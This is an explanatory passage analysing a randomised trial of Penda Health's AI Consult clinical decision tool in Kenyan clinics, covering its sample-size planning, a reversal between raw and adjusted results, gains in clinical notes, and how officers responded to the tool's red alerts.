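The trial was more independent than the pilot. The Gates Foundation funded it, PATH sponsored it, and Kenyan and British researchers led it with PATH. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design, analysis or decision to publish. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

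Agweyu and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 without it. PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), a summary of the protocol, gives the aim as fewer patients who have to come back with unresolved problems or need emergency care. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14. The main outcome was treatment failure, which meant any of these within 14 days:

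- a return to primary care with unresolved symptoms;
- an unplanned move to a hospital or emergency care;
- a safety event, such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or a death.

Six Kenyan family doctors decided which reported events counted, with two doctors assigned to each event. They didn't know which group the officer was in, and neither did the patients or the callers. An independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients.

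The team planned for 2% of patients to have a treatment failure without the tool and 1% with it, and wanted an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The formula from the previous section gives the patients needed in each arm:

7.85 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 2,316

The two arms together need 4,632 patients. The design effect of 1.5 raises that to about 6,950, and allowing for 10% loss of patients raises it to about 7,700. The target of 9,000 left a margin. With about 90 patients per officer, a design effect of 1.5 corresponds to an ICC of only about 0.006, so part of that margin was needed in case officers differed more than expected.

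Everything depends on the assumption that the tool would halve treatment failure. The same calculation gives very different answers for smaller benefits:

| Treatment failure with the tool (2% without) | Reduction | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Half | About 7,700 |
| 1.5% | A quarter | About 36,000 |
| 1.74% | 13%, the same as the fall in treatment errors | About 140,000 |

The third row is generous because it assumes that avoiding an error in the notes always has a proportional effect on the patient. A team that had waited three months for the rollout's results would have had good reason to doubt the first row. It might then have looked for another main outcome, because Penda's whole network could not easily supply 140,000 patients.

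### Two answers from the same trial

The trial enrolled 9,691 patients by 16 July 2025 and analysed 9,347 of them. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). Taken at face value, patients did slightly worse with the tool.

Adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers reversed the direction of the estimated effect. The odds of failure are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio below 1 means lower odds with the tool. The raw odds ratio was about 1.08, and the adjusted one was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08, p = 0.13). The best estimate is therefore about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

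The reversal is possible because the two arms drew their patients from different clinics. In the real trial, the Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, while Pipeline supplied 90 and 585. An invented example with two clinics shows the effect. Suppose the tool cuts failures by a quarter in both, but most of the patients with the tool attend the clinic where failure is common:

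| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A (failure is rare) | 9 of 1,200 (0.75%) | 28 of 2,800 (1%) |
| Clinic B (failure is common) | 84 of 2,800 (3%) | 48 of 1,200 (4%) |
| Both clinics | 93 of 4,000 (2.3%) | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

The tool did better within clinics but worse overall. Comparing patients within the same clinic removes the distortion caused by differences between clinics, so the adjusted figure deserves more weight than the raw one. But the adjusted figure also depends more on the statistical model, and it is hard to be confident in a result that changes direction under adjustment. Agweyu and colleagues add that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

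The rollout had avoided most of this problem by splitting the clinicians within each clinic, because the clinics serve different populations. The trial's published methods describe randomising officers in blocks of four, six or eight and mention no split by clinic. With only 103 officers, chance could easily produce unbalanced groups.

Agweyu and colleagues give two reasons for the trial's limited precision. One is that the trial was designed to detect a larger effect than the one observed, which fits the numbers much better than the other, an event rate "lower than anticipated". If the tool truly cut failures by a quarter, a trial of this size would detect the reduction only about one time in three. The event rate in the comparison arm was 2.0%, exactly as planned, and the trial recorded 196 failures, whereas the plan implied only about 120.

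The researchers' summary, that the tool "was safe but did not reduce treatment failure", is too firm on both claims. The confidence interval includes a worthwhile reduction in treatment failure. The reviewers linked none of the 33 serious events (27 hospital admissions and six deaths) to the tool, but the researchers warn that the trial could not detect rare harms. PATH hired two academics to work out how large a trial would have to be to show an effect on such serious events. They estimated more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend the trial.

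### Better notes, and red alerts half followed

The clearest gain was in the notes. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and with the tool the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the record. These improvements are consistent with those in the rollout.

The team also tracked a few common conditions to see whether better notes came with better care, and found little evidence that they did. Of patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Officers were no more likely to detect high blood pressure or start treating it with the tool. Patients were equally satisfied in both arms.

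Spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient with the tool (95% confidence interval $0.04 to $0.25), while running the language model cost $0.04. The team chose this analysis after seeing the main result, and the $0.04 excludes the cost of building and maintaining the software. Another study would need to confirm the saving before a clinic could budget for it.

To see how officers used the advice, the experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 918 pieces of advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts judged the officer's response justified in 284 cases and unjustified in 716.

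Since officers rejected the advice outright only 232 times, at least 484 of the unjustified responses came from officers who had followed at least some of it. They may have done quick tasks, such as adding a line to the notes, but skipped changing a prescription or calling the patient back. A count of accepted alerts would have given 768 out of 1,000 and hidden this.

The lower rate of unsafe advice, 4.2% against the 7.8% that the earlier panel found for version 1, doesn't establish that version 2 is safer. The two panels used different scales, and red alerts are not a random sample of the tool's output.

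### What the early work predicted, and what it missed

The rollout predicted the trial's general result well. In both, notes were better with the tool, the difference in patients' recovery was small and uncertain, and clinicians left many valid alerts unresolved. The rollout predicted consultation time poorly. Clinicians in the rollout spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit with the tool and 13.0 without it, but in the trial the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both arms. Faster software, more practice, or clinicians paying less attention to the alerts could explain the change.

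The trial did not include the coaching. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives or enforcement, so that the trial would show what happens under routine conditions. The rollout gave reason to expect a smaller effect without coaching, because the tool had reduced treatment errors much less in the induction month than after coaching began. According to the study of the rollout, the tool needed a capable model, a good fit with the clinic's work and active encouragement to succeed.

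Testing the tool without coaching is defensible, because most clinics that buy such a tool will not hire coaches, and a health ministry needs to know what the software does by itself. However, the result provides little evidence about the tool and coaching together, the combination that had looked promising. The trial's main report also doesn't give a left-in-red rate, so readers cannot tell whether officers behaved more as they had in February or in April.

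The short gap between the two studies may also have affected the trial's result. The trial reassigned officers to groups, so if most of them had also taken part in the rollout, about half of the comparison group had just used AI Consult for up to eleven weeks. The fall in first red marks during the rollout suggests that officers learned from the tool, and any lasting learning would improve care in the comparison group and shrink the measured benefit. The trial's stated limitations include officers sharing ideas with colleagues and Penda's already high standard of care, but not this earlier exposure. Keeping the rollout's groups for the trial, as in an internal pilot, would have avoided the problem.

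The trial's 14-day limit could also have hidden missed diagnoses. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant a few months before the July 2026 report. She credits AI Consult, which was still in use a year after the trial, with prompting her to refer him, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. She says she would otherwise have sent him home. Nobody can check that, and one case can't show how often this happens. But a child with an undetected heart defect may seem no worse two weeks later, and the trial would then have recorded his visit as a success.
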